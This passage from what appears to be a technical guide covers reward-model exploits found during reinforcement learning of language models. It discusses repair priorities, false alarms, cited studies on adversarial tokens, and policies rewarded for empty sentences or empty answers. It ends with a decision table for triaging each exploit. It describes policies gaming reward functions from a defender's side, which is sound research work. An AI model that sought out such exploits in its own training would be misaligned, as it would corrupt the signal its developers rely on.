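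Repairing every exploit can waste effort. In the example, 190 of the 200 repairs would fix exploits that the run would never reach. A single retraining can cover many exploits, so the wasted effort is less than 190 separate repairs would take. But Bukharin and colleagues' policies got worse when the reward model was trained on too many adversarial examples, so the training data may not have room for examples of every exploit. In that case, examples of reachable exploits should come first.

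Developers can also learn to ignore alarms if they get too many false ones. If an analyst reports all 200 exploits as urgent, the developers will see 19 false alarms for every real one. If the analyst reports only the exploits that the screen flags, about two in five alarms will be real. The analyst can avoid most of this problem by adding unlikely exploits to the next routine retraining without reporting them as urgent.

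A more serious risk is false comfort, because an empty list of exploits may mean only that the reward function now resists one kind of search. The judge that Li and colleagues repaired with fifty strings would have looked almost perfect to anyone who tested it only on Llama strings. Even when Adv-RM stops finding exploits after two rounds, other methods may still find them. The analyst can set aside some exploits from a different search before the repair, and run a short training test afterwards. A new exploit in the test run would show that the list was incomplete, but finding none is evidence only about runs of about that length with a similar training recipe.

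### Whether resistance to gibberish predicts anything

The case for repairing gibberish exploits would be much stronger if reward models that resist them also resisted the exploits that policies reach during reinforcement learning. No published work appears to have tested this across a reasonable number of reward models, and the closest evidence is mixed.

In tests by Tiwari and colleagues, both tokens found by adversarial search and a trained policy could exploit a small Skywork model. Their Qwen model resisted the tokens but rewarded a policy for an empty opening sentence. Results from two models are little evidence of whether the two methods generally succeed on the same models.

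A much simpler test gave a better hint about the Qwen model. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the question and scored the solution alone, the average score fell by only 0.07, so the score barely depended on whether the solution answered the question. The policy's empty opening sentence exploited a similar weakness. Blanking out parts of the input takes minutes, so it is worth trying before any search that needs a lot of compute.

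Tamber and colleagues tested whether repairing a reward model against one kind of attack also protects it against another. They trained a reward model to resist token swaps chosen by gradient. This training reduced the success rate of those swaps from 95.3% of answers to 68.3%. Swaps to words that fit the context, which are closer to what a policy would write, still succeeded for 97.0% of answers, down from 99.3%. The repair helped a little against these swaps, as finding them took 76 steps on average instead of 49.

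They also combined several repairs, including training on typos, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, and then trained policies against the repaired reward model. A language-model judge preferred these policies to ones trained against the unrepaired model, by 46.3% to 42.6% with a weaker KL penalty and by 46.1% to 39.9% with a stronger one. The rest were ties. The gain is small but consistent. Because the repairs were tested together, it doesn't show how much the resistance to gibberish contributed.

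Li and colleagues' repair of Qwen3-30B had a clearer effect on training. Eight of the 20 runs with the original judge collapsed, and none did with the repaired one. On MATH, the average number of wrong answers accepted per run fell from 655 to 42. The repair also closed the empty-answer exploit, which the search hadn't listed. However, the repair used short, fairly natural strings and realistic wrong answers, so it doesn't show that training on gibberish would have had the same effect.

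*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* instead added a term to reward-model training that keeps the scores in each batch centred on zero. This made the reward model more robust on unfamiliar inputs and led to better policies. This evidence is also indirect, because unfamiliar inputs aren't the same as gibberish.

To test whether repairing gibberish exploits helps, researchers could train three copies of one reward model: one on gibberish, one on exploits that policies had reached, and one on the same number of ordinary answers. They would then train several policies against each copy and compare how often the policies exploited it. If policies exploited the gibberish-trained copy at least as often as the one trained on ordinary answers, the main reason to repair unreachable gibberish would be that the reward model might later be used with a stronger search that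 could reach it.

### What to do with each exploit

The actions below suit a run in which reaching an exploit would be as bad as having to make between a few and about 60 repairs. If the harm would be much greater, the analyst should also repair the exploits listed in the table as ones to watch or leave. If the reward model will be used in many runs, the analyst should count the harm across all of them.

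| Combined result of the checks | Action |
|---|---|
| The starting policy already produces the exploit, and it scores above other answers to the same prompts | Repair the whole exploit class before training |
| Samples contain no example, but importance sampling or a lower bound implies at least one hit during the run | Repair it, or run a seeded test first if the repair is expensive |
| Samples contain no example and the estimate is far below one hit, but each component raises the reward | Watch it, rescore it at every checkpoint and prepare a repair |
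| A seeded exploit grows, but the unseeded policy seems very unlikely to find it | Keep it out of the fine-tuning data and monitor for it |
| A seeded exploit shrinks from every starting rate, at the planned batch size | Leave it for this run, and test again if the recipe changes |
| The shortest working form costs hundreds of nats, partial forms score badly and no natural version works | Leave it, or add it to the next routine retraining |
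| The score disappears when the exploit goes through the normal tokenizer | Remove it from the list for ordinary training runs |
| A checkpoint shows the exploit's surprisal falling towards the logarithm of the rollouts that remain | Check again soon, and pause to repair it if the fall continues |
| The estimates disagree, or nobody can run the checks | Use the highest credible probability in the cost rule |
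| The search finds nothing | Try empty, unfinished and off-topic answers by hand, then run a short training test with a stricter measure |
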